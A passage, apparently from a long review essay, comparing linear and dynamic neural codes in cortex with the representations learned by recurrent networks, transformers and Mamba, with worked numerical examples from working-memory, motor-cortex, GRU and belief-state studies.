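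Real tuning curves overlap, which lowers these numbers. De and Chaudhuri prove that for common tuning curves the linear dimension still grows at least exponentially with the number of variables, and that narrower tuning increases it. With a few variables, it can reach many thousands. Their proof assumes that the variables take all their possible values and that there are enough neurons to cover them. An experiment with two choices and a handful of stimuli may sample so little of a curved code that the code looks flat.

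Variables can still be decoded linearly from a code with high curvature. In the corridor, a readout with weights 1 to 10 gives the exact section the animal is in. But the code has no fixed direction for moving forward, because each step silences one neuron and activates another. A decoder fitted only in the first half of the corridor would also fail in the second half, because it was never fitted to the neurons active there. Such a code passes the usual linear-probe test within one condition, but it isn't abstract.

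Recurrent circuits can produce curved codes as readily as straight ones. In models of the system that tracks which way an animal is facing, the neurons have the same kinds of recurrent interaction as in a line attractor, but are connected so that the stable states form a ring. Chung and Abbott describe a study that recovered such a ring from recordings in mammals. Whether the stable states form a line or a ring depends on *W*, so recurrence alone is weak evidence that cortex represents a variable along a fixed direction.

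Studies that begin by reducing neural activity to a few high-variance directions are better at finding linear codes than at estimating how common they are in cortex. Brennan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *One dimensional approximations of neuronal dynamics reveal computational strategy* that a trajectory can use different dimensions in different parts of activation space, so a single set of linear axes may show some of its features and hide others. *Task-dependent recurrent dynamics in visual cortex* used a nonlinear decoder and found that switching tasks changed the stable states of activity in higher visual areas of macaques, a change that the usual reduction could have obscured.

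## Neural codes that change direction over time

The third premise of the separate-causes argument is that cortex may carry information in trajectories rather than in any fixed direction. Suppose two neurons encode a yes-or-no variable, with "yes" starting at (1, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0), and the whole pattern rotates by 30 degrees at each step. "Yes" becomes (0.87, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.87), then (0, 1). For "yes", a readout that keeps the weights (1, 0) gives 1, 0.87, 0.5 and finally 0, while a readout refitted at each step gives 1 every time.

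A neural code can change direction over time and still be linear at each moment. Finding such a code in cortex would be evidence against a fixed direction, but not against linear readability.

### Training at one time and testing at another

Neuroscientists look for moving codes with cross-temporal decoding. They fit a decoder to the activity at one moment, test it at another, and repeat this for every pair of moments. For the turning code, the readings for "yes" form this matrix:

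| Readout fitted at | Tested at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |

The high values along the diagonal mean the information is present throughout, and the lower values off the diagonal mean the code changes direction over time. A fixed direction would fill the whole matrix with ones. If a code changed direction for a while and then stayed fixed, the matrix would have a narrow diagonal stripe that widened into a square block.

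Most studies report how often a decoder is right. This accuracy can fall only slightly when the direction turns, so good transfer between two moments doesn't show that the direction stayed the same. If each reading in the example carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the decoder is right 98% of the time when it is trained and tested at the same step. A turn of 30 degrees lowers this to 96%, and a turn of 60 degrees lowers it to 84%.

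Poor transfer can also mislead, because a signal may weaken without changing direction. A decoder fitted to early activity would then do badly on later activity, but so would a decoder fitted to the later activity itself. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* therefore counts a code as dynamic only if decoding across two moments is worse than decoding within either of them.

### Working memory moves, then settles

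Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds, is a good test case because the remembered item stays the same, so any change must be in the code. In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013) analysed 627 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. A cue at the start of each trial indicated which of three stimuli was the target, and the monkey had to wait for that stimulus while ignoring others.

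A decoder trained on prefrontal activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue appeared could distinguish the cues only until about 200 milliseconds, and then performed at chance. The activity still carried information about the cue, since decoders trained and tested at the same moment did best at around 230 milliseconds and remained fairly accurate afterwards. Decoders trained later transferred better to other times. By 400 to 450 milliseconds, the code was stable enough that a decoder trained then kept working long into the delay. Decoders trained during the cue or the delay failed when the target appeared, so the stable code was not a preview of the target.

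Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, examined longer delays of three seconds. Monkeys remembered a location in one task (645 prefrontal neurons) and the frequency of a vibration on a finger in the other (479 prefrontal neurons). Overall activity changed strongly throughout the delay, which might suggest that how the neurons encoded the memories was changing too.

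To check, Murray and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over the delay and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages varied most across items. This gave a fixed subspace with two dimensions for location and one for frequency, which they compared with a subspace refitted every quarter of a second. During the delay, the two decoded the remembered item about equally well. The refitted subspace was clearly better only during the cue and shortly after it. A subspace fitted at one moment did worse than the fixed one when applied to activity more than half a second away.

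Adding a third neuron to the turning example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose this neuron stays at 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" while the other two keep turning, so "yes" starts as (1, 0, 1). A decoder fitted then might use the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5). Its output for "yes" would fall from 1 to 0.5 after three steps and to 0 after six, so the code would seem to move. But the weights (0, 0, 1) would give 1 at every step. If a decoder fitted at one moment works poorly at another, it relied on something that moved, but other weights may work at every moment.

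Murray and colleagues also give a reason to expect a fixed direction. If a memory had only a moving code, the brain areas that use it would need different weights at different times, and a way to track elapsed time to choose between them. Both of their tasks had a fixed three-second delay, so a moving code read with one set of weights at the end of the delay would have been enough, but the monkeys' prefrontal cortex still had a stable code. Their reason is a version of the argument from reading by weighted sums in "Causes that brains and language models could share". It would apply to any system that must use a variable at unpredictable times but can't change its readout weights quickly.

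Murray and colleagues acknowledge that most neurons came from separate sessions, as in the motion and colour study, so the analysis can't show whether the code also drifted within single trials.

Even the parts of a code that change may do so in an orderly way. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, studied four animals in three versions of a task that required an eye movement to a remembered location. The code changed as the animals saw the cue, stored it and responded, but the locations kept the same arrangement relative to one another in activation space. A rotation has this effect, because it changes directions but not distances. *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex* reports a similar result in auditory cortex, where the tuning of individual neurons drifted but the relative distances between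 sounds did not. A comparison of brains and language models based only on such distances would not detect this kind of change.

### Turning a memory away from new input

A neural code that changes direction over time can protect a memory from interference by new sensory input. In *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, Libby and Buschman played sequences of four chords to mice. The numbers given here are from the 2019 preprint; the final version appeared in 2021. Each sequence began with the chords A and B or with X and Y. Chord C usually followed A and B, and a different chord, C*, usually followed X and Y. Over four days, they recorded from 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice.

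On the first day, the direction separating A from X was 94 degrees from the direction separating C from C*. By the fourth day the angle was 77 degrees, so hearing A already moved activity partway towards C. This made the next chord easier to predict but damaged the record of the first. When C* unexpectedly followed A, activity along the original direction reversed, as if the mouse had heard X. A decoder trained on activity from later in the sequence could still recover the first chord, though, using a direction 94 degrees from the one separating C from C*.

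Two groups of neurons produced the change. "Stable" neurons kept their preference for A or X throughout the sequence, and "switching" neurons reversed theirs. With one neuron of each kind, A is (1, 1) at first and (1, −1) later, a turn of 90 degrees. X is (−1, −1) and then (−1, 1). To exaggerate the overlap between chords, suppose that C* adds (−1, −1). When it follows A, the activity becomes (0, −2), and three readouts give different answers:

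- The original weights, (0.5, 0.5), return −1, which wrongly indicates X.
- The stable neuron alone, with weights (1, 0), returns 0 and can't tell A from X.
- The rotated weights, (0.5, −0.5), return 1, which correctly indicates A.

Before the new chord arrives, a fixed readout can recover the memory from the stable neuron alone. That readout is no longer reliable once the chord has changed the neuron's activity. Rotating the memory protects it but moves it away from its original direction. In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Buschman compares this to running out of room on a sheet of notes, rotating the page and writing in the margin. The magazine also reports that, in the pair's models, combining stable and switching neurons took fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

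*Overcoming sensory-memory interference in artificial and biological neural networks* (2024) reports a similar solution in artificial recurrent networks, which protect memories with a mixture of static and dynamic codes. In the mouse experiment, however, the animals listened without having to respond. A decoder could read the rotated code, but the task did not test whether the mice used it.

### Why a memory might start in another direction

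Interference can't explain all of the movement, because prefrontal codes also change when no new stimulus arrives. In *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) suggest that the movement comes from an efficient way of storing a memory. They built networks that settle into a different persistent state for each of six cues, then searched for the starting activity of limited size that made the cue easiest to decode at the end of the delay.

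In symmetric networks, where any two neurons influence each other equally, the best starting activity resembled the persistent state. Classic models of memory use symmetric connections, but cortex is unlikely to have them, partly because its excitatory and inhibitory neurons are separate cells. In networks that didn't have to be symmetric, the best starting activity was nearly at right angles to the persistent state. Forcing it into the same subspace as the persistent states made the memory worse.

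Two units are enough to show why. The first keeps its activity from one step to the next. At each step, the second loses half its activity and adds 1.5 times its current activity to the first.

| Step | Start along the memory direction | Start at right angles to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2.25, 0.25) |
| Eventually | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

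An input at right angles to the memory direction leaves a memory three times as strong as an input of the same size along it. The strongest memory, with a final value of 3.16, comes from an input about 72 degrees from the memory direction. In a symmetric network, the second unit couldn't send input to the first without receiving some back, and activity perpendicular to the memory direction would decay.

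The weights (1, 0) decode the settled memory perfectly but give 0 at the start, so a decoder trained late in the delay would fail early on, as in the monkeys. Stroud and colleagues report that prefrontal recordings match a key prediction of the theory. In this theory, the early movement is how the circuit reaches a fixed direction, so the same mechanism can produce both a moving code and a line attractor.

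Bondanelli and Ostojic (2020), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, study circuits that have no persistent state. After a brief input, activity in their networks follows the linear equation that describes a recurrent circuit near a fixed point, with connection strengths *J* and time in units of the leak's time constant. Activity eventually returns to zero, but some inputs may first make it grow. Such growth is possible if and only if the largest eigenvalue of (*J* + *J*ᵀ)/2, the symmetric part of the connections, is greater than 1. A stable network with symmetric connections cannot meet this condition. A large network with random connections, whose strengths have variance *g*²/*N* for *N* neurons, is stable if *g* is below 1 and amplifies some inputs if *g* is above 1/√2 (about 0.71).

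For instance, if the only connection between two neurons is an excitatory one of strength 6 from the second to the first, the eigenvalue is 3. An input of (0, 1) becomes about (2.2, 0.37) after one time constant and (0.2, 0.01) after five. A decoder works best midway along this path, reading mostly from the first neuron, which the input never reached directly. Bondanelli and Ostojic show how to design networks that send chosen inputs to chosen perpendicular outputs in this way. The number of inputs these networks can handle grows in proportion to their size.

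The same algebra limits what trajectories can do to a code. The state at time *t* is a fixed matrix times the initial state:

*r*(*t*) = *P*ₜ *r*(0), with *P*ₜ = exp(*t*(*J* − *I*))

where *I* is the identity matrix. A matrix exponential always has an inverse, so if the weights *w* read a variable at the start, the weights *w* *P*ₜ⁻¹ read it at time *t*. Noise may drown a signal that has shrunk, but a linear recurrent circuit can't turn a linear code into a nonlinear one. Putting information in trajectories would make a code nonlinear only if the dynamics were nonlinear as well, and even then it might not. This matters for cortex because the prefrontal dynamics that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted were close to linear within each context.

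Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, question whether memories should settle at all. They point out that noise pushes activity along an attractor and nothing pushes it back, so the memory drifts. They optimised linear networks to resist noise and, in most cases, also to keep activity low. The networks developed rotations that continued through the delay, and they resisted noise better and kept activity lower than attractor networks did. Ritter and Chadwick also report rotations in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex.

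The editors of *eLife*, which published the preprint with reviews, call the evidence incomplete, partly because the study trained only linear networks and made few comparisons with other models. A memory that only rotates is also hard to reconcile with the fixed subspace that Murray and colleagues found. The two teams used different recordings, so running both analyses on the same neurons would help.

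### Paths that generate movement

The most influential evidence for coding by trajectories comes from motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. Neuroscientists long described its neurons as representing features of a movement. In their review, Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, give the standard formula for a neuron's firing rate during a reach:

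*D* = *b* + *a* cos(θ − PD)

Here θ is the direction of the reach and PD is the neuron's preferred direction. If *b* is 20 and *a* is 10, the neuron fires 30 times a second for reaches in its preferred direction and 10 times a second for reaches in the opposite direction. The sum of many neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how far that neuron's rate is above or below its baseline, estimates the reach. This linear readout has guided cursors and robotic arms.

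But many motor neurons don't follow the formula for long. Some fire most for one direction while the animal prepares to move and for another during the movement, and others change their preferred direction with speed. The dynamical-systems view holds that these neurons are part of a circuit whose changing state generates the movement rather than describing it.

The best-known evidence for this view is a 2012 study by Churchland and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues summarise. The study used jPCA, a method that searches for planes in which activity rotates. Activity in motor cortex rotated even during a single reach, when the arm was not moving rhythmically.

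Lebedev and colleagues objected that jPCA would find rotations in any population whose neurons fire in a consistent order. If one neuron peaks first and another peaks slightly later, the activity goes from (1, 0) through (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 1), which is a quarter turn. A chain of neurons that merely passed on a delayed signal would produce the same rotation, so rotations alone are weak evidence about mechanism. According to Wang and colleagues, later work tended to agree that the rotation is a by-product of the method, but also that a dynamical system explains activity during reaching better than a representation of movement does.

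Whichever view is right, a weighted sum with fixed weights can still read the commands. In the turning code, the weights (1, 0) gave 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0. These falling readings were errors because the variable was a constant "yes", but if the variable is how hard a muscle should pull at each moment, they are a smoothly falling command. The direction for the muscle's pull stays fixed even though the direction for which reach is being made moves. So whether a brain area has fixed directions depends on which variable is being read.

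Saxena, Russo and colleagues tested the generating view in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (2022), using two monkeys that turned a pedal by hand at eight speeds. They trained 100 recurrent networks to produce the monkeys' measured muscle activity, and 96 succeeded. In these networks, activity traced an ellipse at each speed, and these ellipses were stacked along a third dimension. The muscle activity followed much less regular paths, but linear readouts of the networks reproduced it almost perfectly.

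Activity in motor cortex had the same stacked ellipses. The leading patterns in the networks also explained the activity of individual neurons better than the leading patterns in the muscles did, and the difference was significant for 90 of the 96 networks. The advantage was between 41 and 55 percentage points of explained variance for one monkey cycling forward, and between 3 and 14 points for the other three combinations of monkey and direction.

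Saxena and colleagues explain the ellipses by a constraint on any circuit whose current state determines its next one. Two muscles might both be at half strength twice in a cycle, once while they tighten and once while they relax. If the circuit's state consisted only of the two muscles' strengths, the same state would have to lead to tightening at one moment and relaxing at the other. Activity in additional dimensions distinguishes the two moments, and it need not affect the output to the muscles. Much of the activity in motor cortex may therefore keep the circuit's states in the right order without being part of the command to the muscles.

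Saxena and colleagues also ran a test that resembles steering in language models. They pushed the state of one network along the plane of the ellipse, in a direction that the muscle readout did not use, and this permanently shifted the timing of the cycle. Pushing the state in a direction that the readout did use had almost no effect on the later course of the ellipse. So the direction that best decodes an output does not necessarily control what the system does next.

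Cortex also appears to prepare movements along directions that the readout ignores. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, review evidence that activity during preparation is nearly at right angles to activity during movement and has no direct effect on the muscles. For example, if a muscle responds to the first neuron's activity minus the second's, activity of (2, 2) can hold a plan without moving the muscle, and a change to (2, 0) starts the movement. Similarly, *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* reports that the code for a chosen goal was almost static until about 200 milliseconds after the signal to act, and then changed markedly.

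Brain-computer interfaces offer a stronger test of whether the circuit generates these paths, because the experimenter decides which weighted sum of activity moves a cursor. If connections determine the path, a monkey should find it hard to produce the same states in a different order, even for a reward. According to Almani and colleagues, recent studies of this kind have demonstrated that connectivity constrains how activity unfolds. They also describe earlier work in which monkeys learned a new cursor mapping faster if it relied on patterns their neurons already produced together.

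These constraints support the generating view but don't rule out linear codes. An experimenter who moves a cursor with a weighted sum already relies on a linear readout.

### How analysis choices shape the result

Most of these trajectories are paths through a few dimensions that researchers extracted from recordings of hundreds of neurons. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes two ways to interpret such results. Under the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient way to summarise data, while under the strong principle, the few dimensions are the signals the circuit computes with. He shows that ordinary choices in the analysis can make either principle seem true, and suspects that both apply in the brain.

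How many dimensions count as "few" is debatable. One study needed 128 dimensions to capture about 86% of the variance shared among some 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. The study describes this as high-dimensional, but Humphries points out that 128 is only about 1% of the dimensions available. Linear methods also overestimate the number of dimensions in curved codes, such as the one for position in a corridor, while simple tasks can lead to underestimates.

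The length of the time bins also matters. In recordings from 95 neurons of a sea slug, Humphries found that the number of dimensions fell as the bins grew longer. Long bins can also make a moving code look more stable than it is. If a code turns by 90 degrees within one bin, its average points in the intermediate direction and keeps 90% of the original length, so the turn is almost undetectable. Stokes and colleagues used windows of 50 milliseconds, whereas Murray and colleagues used bins of 250 milliseconds, which would largely hide the changes that Stokes and colleagues saw in the first quarter of a second after the cue. The longer bins would not hide slow rotation in the stable code that Murray and colleagues found during the delay, but their analysis can't exclude a faster component alongside it.

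Murray and colleagues warn that methods that search directly for the most stable subspace can find apparently stable codes even in a model whose activity is chaotic. They chose their subspace without using any information about timing, partly because simple forms of learning at synapses could also find it. A fixed direction found by a method that rewards stability might reflect the analyst's search more than anything a downstream neuron could use.

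## Recurrent networks without a residual stream

Researchers can't rewire cortex to find out why it has linear codes, but they can train artificial recurrent networks and inspect every unit. These networks pass a state from one step to the next and don't need a stack of layers that add to a shared stream. In practice, the same recurrent architecture can learn either linear or nonlinear codes, so linear codes don't require a residual stream, and recurrence itself doesn't favour nonlinear ones.

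Taking away the residual stream does not take away addition, though. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, updates its state as

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*) *h*(*t* − 1) + *z* *u*

Here *u* is a candidate state, a nonlinear function of the current input and the old state, and *z* is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each unit. A unit at 4 with a candidate of 2 and a gate of 0.5 moves to 3. A gate of 0 leaves the unit unchanged. The update has the same leaky form as the cortical models, except that the leak varies across units and steps.

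### Storing position as size

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The network read the sequence, received a start marker and then had to reproduce the tokens in order, with each token it produced fed back as its next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones practically all.

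The obvious linear solution stores the token at each position in its own subspace of the final state. Swapping the contents of one of these subspaces between two states should then swap the tokens at that position. For example, if the first-position contents of the state for A B C are replaced with those from the state for D E F, the network should output D B C. Csordás and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the subspaces that made these swaps work best. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a third intervention that doesn't assume separate subspaces. This third intervention subtracts the old token's vector from the state and adds the new token's vector, scaling both by a factor that depends on the position.

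| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap single-token subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap token-pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Exchange scaled token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks have a linear code for each position, and the smallest do not. The last row alone doesn't show this, because exchanging scaled vectors works at every size. The gates are clearer evidence. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different groups of units closed abruptly at different positions, so each group stored one token unchanged from then on. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the same units at a smaller scale than the one before. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential shrinking from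 their scaling rule, its accuracy dropped to 21%.

A single unit is enough to see how such a code works. Let A contribute +1 and B contribute −1, and scale the second token by 0.1:

| Sequence | State |
| --- | --- |
| AA | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| AB | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| BA | −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 |
| BB | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |

A cut-off at 0 reads the first token perfectly. But the second token is B, A, B and A from the lowest state to the highest, so no cut-off can separate the As from the Bs. The best one gets three of the four sequences right. To read the second token, a decoder has to identify the first and subtract it. For AB this leaves 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the second token is B.

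The small GRUs do much the same when they repeat a sequence. The first token makes the largest contribution to the state, so the network outputs it. The token then comes back as an input, the network removes its contribution, and the second token's contribution becomes the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

The state in the example is an exact sum of scaled token vectors. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network that makes the addition explicit. It adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at 0.4 of full size, the third at 0.16 and so on, then subtracts each vector as it repeats that token. The scales after the first sum to less than 0.67, so the first remaining token always dominates. All five trained copies solved the task perfectly. Nothing in the network's memory decays while it reads,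 just as nothing decays on a transformer's skip path, yet the later tokens aren't linearly readable. A running sum therefore doesn't guarantee linear access to its inputs.

### The decoding procedure matters as well as size

Crowding partly explains the nonlinear code. A code with a separate direction for each of 30 symbols at nine positions needs 270 directions, which can't all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions. The magnitude code needs only 30 directions and reuses them at different scales.

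But 64 units turn out to be enough for a linear code. Csordás and colleagues trained the same kind of GRU without feedback, so that it received a blank instead of its own last output while repeating. The networks with 64 units still solved the task, and their codes were quite different:

| Test on the 64-unit networks | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
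| Small nonlinear network as a probe | 4% | 95% |
| Swap single-token subspaces | 0% | 37% |
| Swap token-pair subspaces | 1% | 95% |

In networks without feedback that had at least 128 units, swapping single-token subspaces worked essentially every time. With 48 units, no intervention succeeded more than 24% of the time, but those networks also did worse at the task, so they are weak evidence about which code a network of that size would use if it did the task well.

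The size and the update rule are the same in both columns of the table, and only the decoding procedure differs. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a code takes whatever form the next stage of processing can use. A network that can subtract one token before decoding the next doesn't need a linear code for the whole sequence. Without feedback, it can't remove tokens this way, so they have to be accessible by other means.

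Language models also receive their own output back one token at a time, so the same pressure could act on them. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers and in recurrent language models such as Mamba, but did not test this. One reason for doubt is that the contents of an onion code can be accessed only in order, while a language model may need any earlier fact at any moment.

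### Beliefs about hidden causes

The repeat task demands exact recall. When networks learn to predict instead, the evidence points towards linear codes, with or without a residual stream.

Suppose a source emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts again. An observer who joins midway doesn't know which phase comes next, and can only assign a probability to each. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. In the order "0 next, 1 next, random next", the belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the observer now sees a 1, there are two explanations:

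- The source was in its "1" phase, which has probability 1/3. A random digit comes next.
- The source was in its random phase and happened to emit a 1, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A 0 comes next.

Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). A second 1 would settle the matter, because only the random phase can follow a 1 with another 1, and the belief would become (1, 0, 0). In general, an observer with belief η who sees the token *x* moves to

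η′ = η*T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ)

where the matrix *T*ₓ holds the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from each hidden state to each other one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sources like this and looked for the beliefs in their activity. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the fractal closely, and a map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

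A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Shai and colleagues could not read the beliefs from any single layer, only from all the layers joined into one long vector, so this code fails if readability is defined as a property of one layer. Different beliefs can imply the same next-token probabilities, which partly explains the result for the final layer. In the first example, the belief after a 1 and then a 0 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which makes 0 and 1 equally likely, as they are at the start. This belief and the starting one differ only in what they imply about later tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves more generally that next-token training doesn't guarantee a full belief state in the vector that enters the output step.

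Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second source perfectly without a linear code for the beliefs. So neither the architecture nor perfect prediction forces the code to be linear, and training must be part of the reason when it is.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues expected their result to hold in other architectures that had a residual stream and learned to predict future tokens. The residual stream now looks unnecessary. They already cited a hackathon project by Keenan Pepper that had found the same geometry in recurrent networks. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) then compared transformers with GRUs, LSTMs (an older gated design) and plain recurrent networks, and reported essentially the same belief geometry in all four. The plain networks are the most informative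 case because they compute their whole state afresh at each step, as *f*(*Wh* + *Ux*), without even the additive update of a GRU.

Riechers and colleagues used Mess3 and two stranger sources, which no finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate. Short vectors from the mathematics of quantum theory and its generalisations can still describe the beliefs about these two sources. The networks themselves are ordinary neural networks. The team compared the theoretical angles between beliefs with the angles they recovered from the networks. In transformers and LSTMs, the two agreed with an *R*² of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. Conventional approximations to the two stranger sources reached only 0.36 to 0.56, and untrained networks gave poor fits.

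In the recurrent networks, a single linear map worked for contexts of different lengths, so the same readout worked as the state changed over time. This is a good counterexample to the idea that recurrence scatters information into changing trajectories. But the main analysis again joined all the layers, which makes a linear fit easier.

Networks might represent beliefs linearly because, as Riechers and colleagues point out, the probability of any future is a weighted sum of the belief's entries. With the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3), the probability that the next token is 0 is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A mixture of two beliefs therefore implies the same mixture of predictions, regardless of what system makes them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a softmax output needs the logarithms of probabilities, which are not weighted sums of beliefs. Riechers and colleagues say the argument might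 extend to biological networks, but they did not investigate this.

These networks also had many more dimensions than they needed, since the beliefs for Mess3 occupy only two out of 64. In the repeat task, nine tokens from 30 symbols can form about 20 trillion sequences, and a linear code for the full belief over them would need almost as many dimensions. Even the GRUs with 1,024 units could only have a linear code for each position separately. Shai and colleagues accept that a model of natural language would have to compress its beliefs, and the experiments leave open whether the compressed code would still be linear.

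### Similar dynamics with different geometry

Riechers and colleagues call belief geometry universal across architectures, but an earlier and much larger comparison seems to contradict them. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. The networks covered four recurrent architectures and two activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside the units. Their geometry varied systematically with both architecture and activation function.

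Riechers and colleagues fitted a map that picks out the beliefs and ignores all other activity, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept the directions that explain most of the variance, paired the best-matching weighted sums from two networks, and averaged the correlations. Networks can share a linear code for a variable and still have quite different geometry overall. For example, suppose two networks carry the same variable in their first unit and unrelated quantities in their second. The weights (1, 0) read the variable from both, but the average correlation is only (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

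Their measure also poorly reflected what the networks had learned. On one task, trained networks whose activation function outputs zero for negative inputs were more similar, on average, to untrained networks with that function than either group was to networks with the other function.

The layout of fixed points varied much less. In one task, three inputs occasionally jumped to +1 or −1, and the network had to remember the latest jump on each. The networks stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, with unstable fixed points between them that directed activity from one to another. The map of which point led to which was very similar across the architectures. The eight stable points sat roughly at the corners of a cube, so changing one memory moved the state in about the same direction whatever the other two were. Training with a linear readout forces each memory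 to be linearly readable but doesn't force the cube's edges to be parallel.

The agreement had limits. On a version of the task in which monkeys had judged motion or colour, all the architectures approximated a line attractor, but its layout differed between the two activation functions. Plain networks held the running total in a single persistent pattern of activity, while gated networks spread it over many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10% of the total, from the memory comparison.

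### Directions that depend on an input's age

A network that must remember recent inputs has to keep an input from one step ago apart from the same input two steps ago. In a linear recurrent network this happens automatically. If an input *x* enters along the vector *v* and the connections multiply the state by *W* at each step, the state is

*h*(*t*) = *v* *x*(*t*) + *Wv* *x*(*t* − 1) + *W*²*v* *x*(*t* − 2) + …

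so each age has its own direction. With many inputs and a long memory, there are soon more combinations of input and age than units, and their directions overlap. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, call this temporal superposition.

Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and each step rotates the state by 90 degrees and halves it. An input of 1 contributes (1, 0) to the state when it arrives, then (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0) and (0, −0.125) over the next three steps. The weights (0, 2) recover the input from one step ago, but they also add −0.25 times the input from three steps ago. Faster shrinking would reduce this interference but also weaken the signal.

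As with features that share units, a nonlinear step can remove the interference when inputs are rare. Suppose the network outputs max(0, reading). If only the input from three steps ago was present, the reading of −0.25 becomes 0, which is correct. If the input from one step ago was present too, the reading is 0.75 and the nonlinear step doesn't help. Sharma and colleagues found two corresponding regimes in trained networks, which behaved almost linearly when inputs were frequent but used a region of activation space where old inputs cause no interference when inputs were sparse. The change between the regimes was abrupt. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the same contrast as gradual forgetting in linear networks and sharp forgetting in nonlinear ones.

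Thus, when inputs are sparse, a nonlinear readout can help even if all the contributions add. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

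A recurrent network with enough units can avoid the overlap entirely. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes one in which every past input has its own block of units and moves down one block at each step. It solved copying tasks with delays of 100 and 250 steps, which a plain recurrent network failed to learn, but its state grows with the length of the memory. Each input stays separate from the others, but the units that encode it change at every step. The large GRUs of Csordás and colleagues also avoid overlap, but they do so by closing the gates on each token, which leaves it in the units where it arrived.

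## Recurrent states and shifting directions in language models

The recurrent networks in the previous section were mostly small and trained on artificial tasks, but some full-sized language models are recurrent too. The best-known is Mamba, a state-space model. It has skip connections around its blocks, so it combines a residual stream across layers with a recurrent state across tokens.

### A second place to look for concepts

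Each Mamba block updates its state *s* at every token and then reads from it:

*s*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) *s*(*t* − 1) + *B*(*t*) *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) *s*(*t*) + *D*(*t*) *x*(*t*)

Here *x* is the input at the current token and *y* is the output, which the block processes further and adds to the residual stream. *A* determines how much of the old state remains, *B* writes the new input into the state, *C* reads from the state, and *D* passes the current input directly to the output. Because the coefficients can depend on the input, the model can preserve its state at one token and clear it at another.

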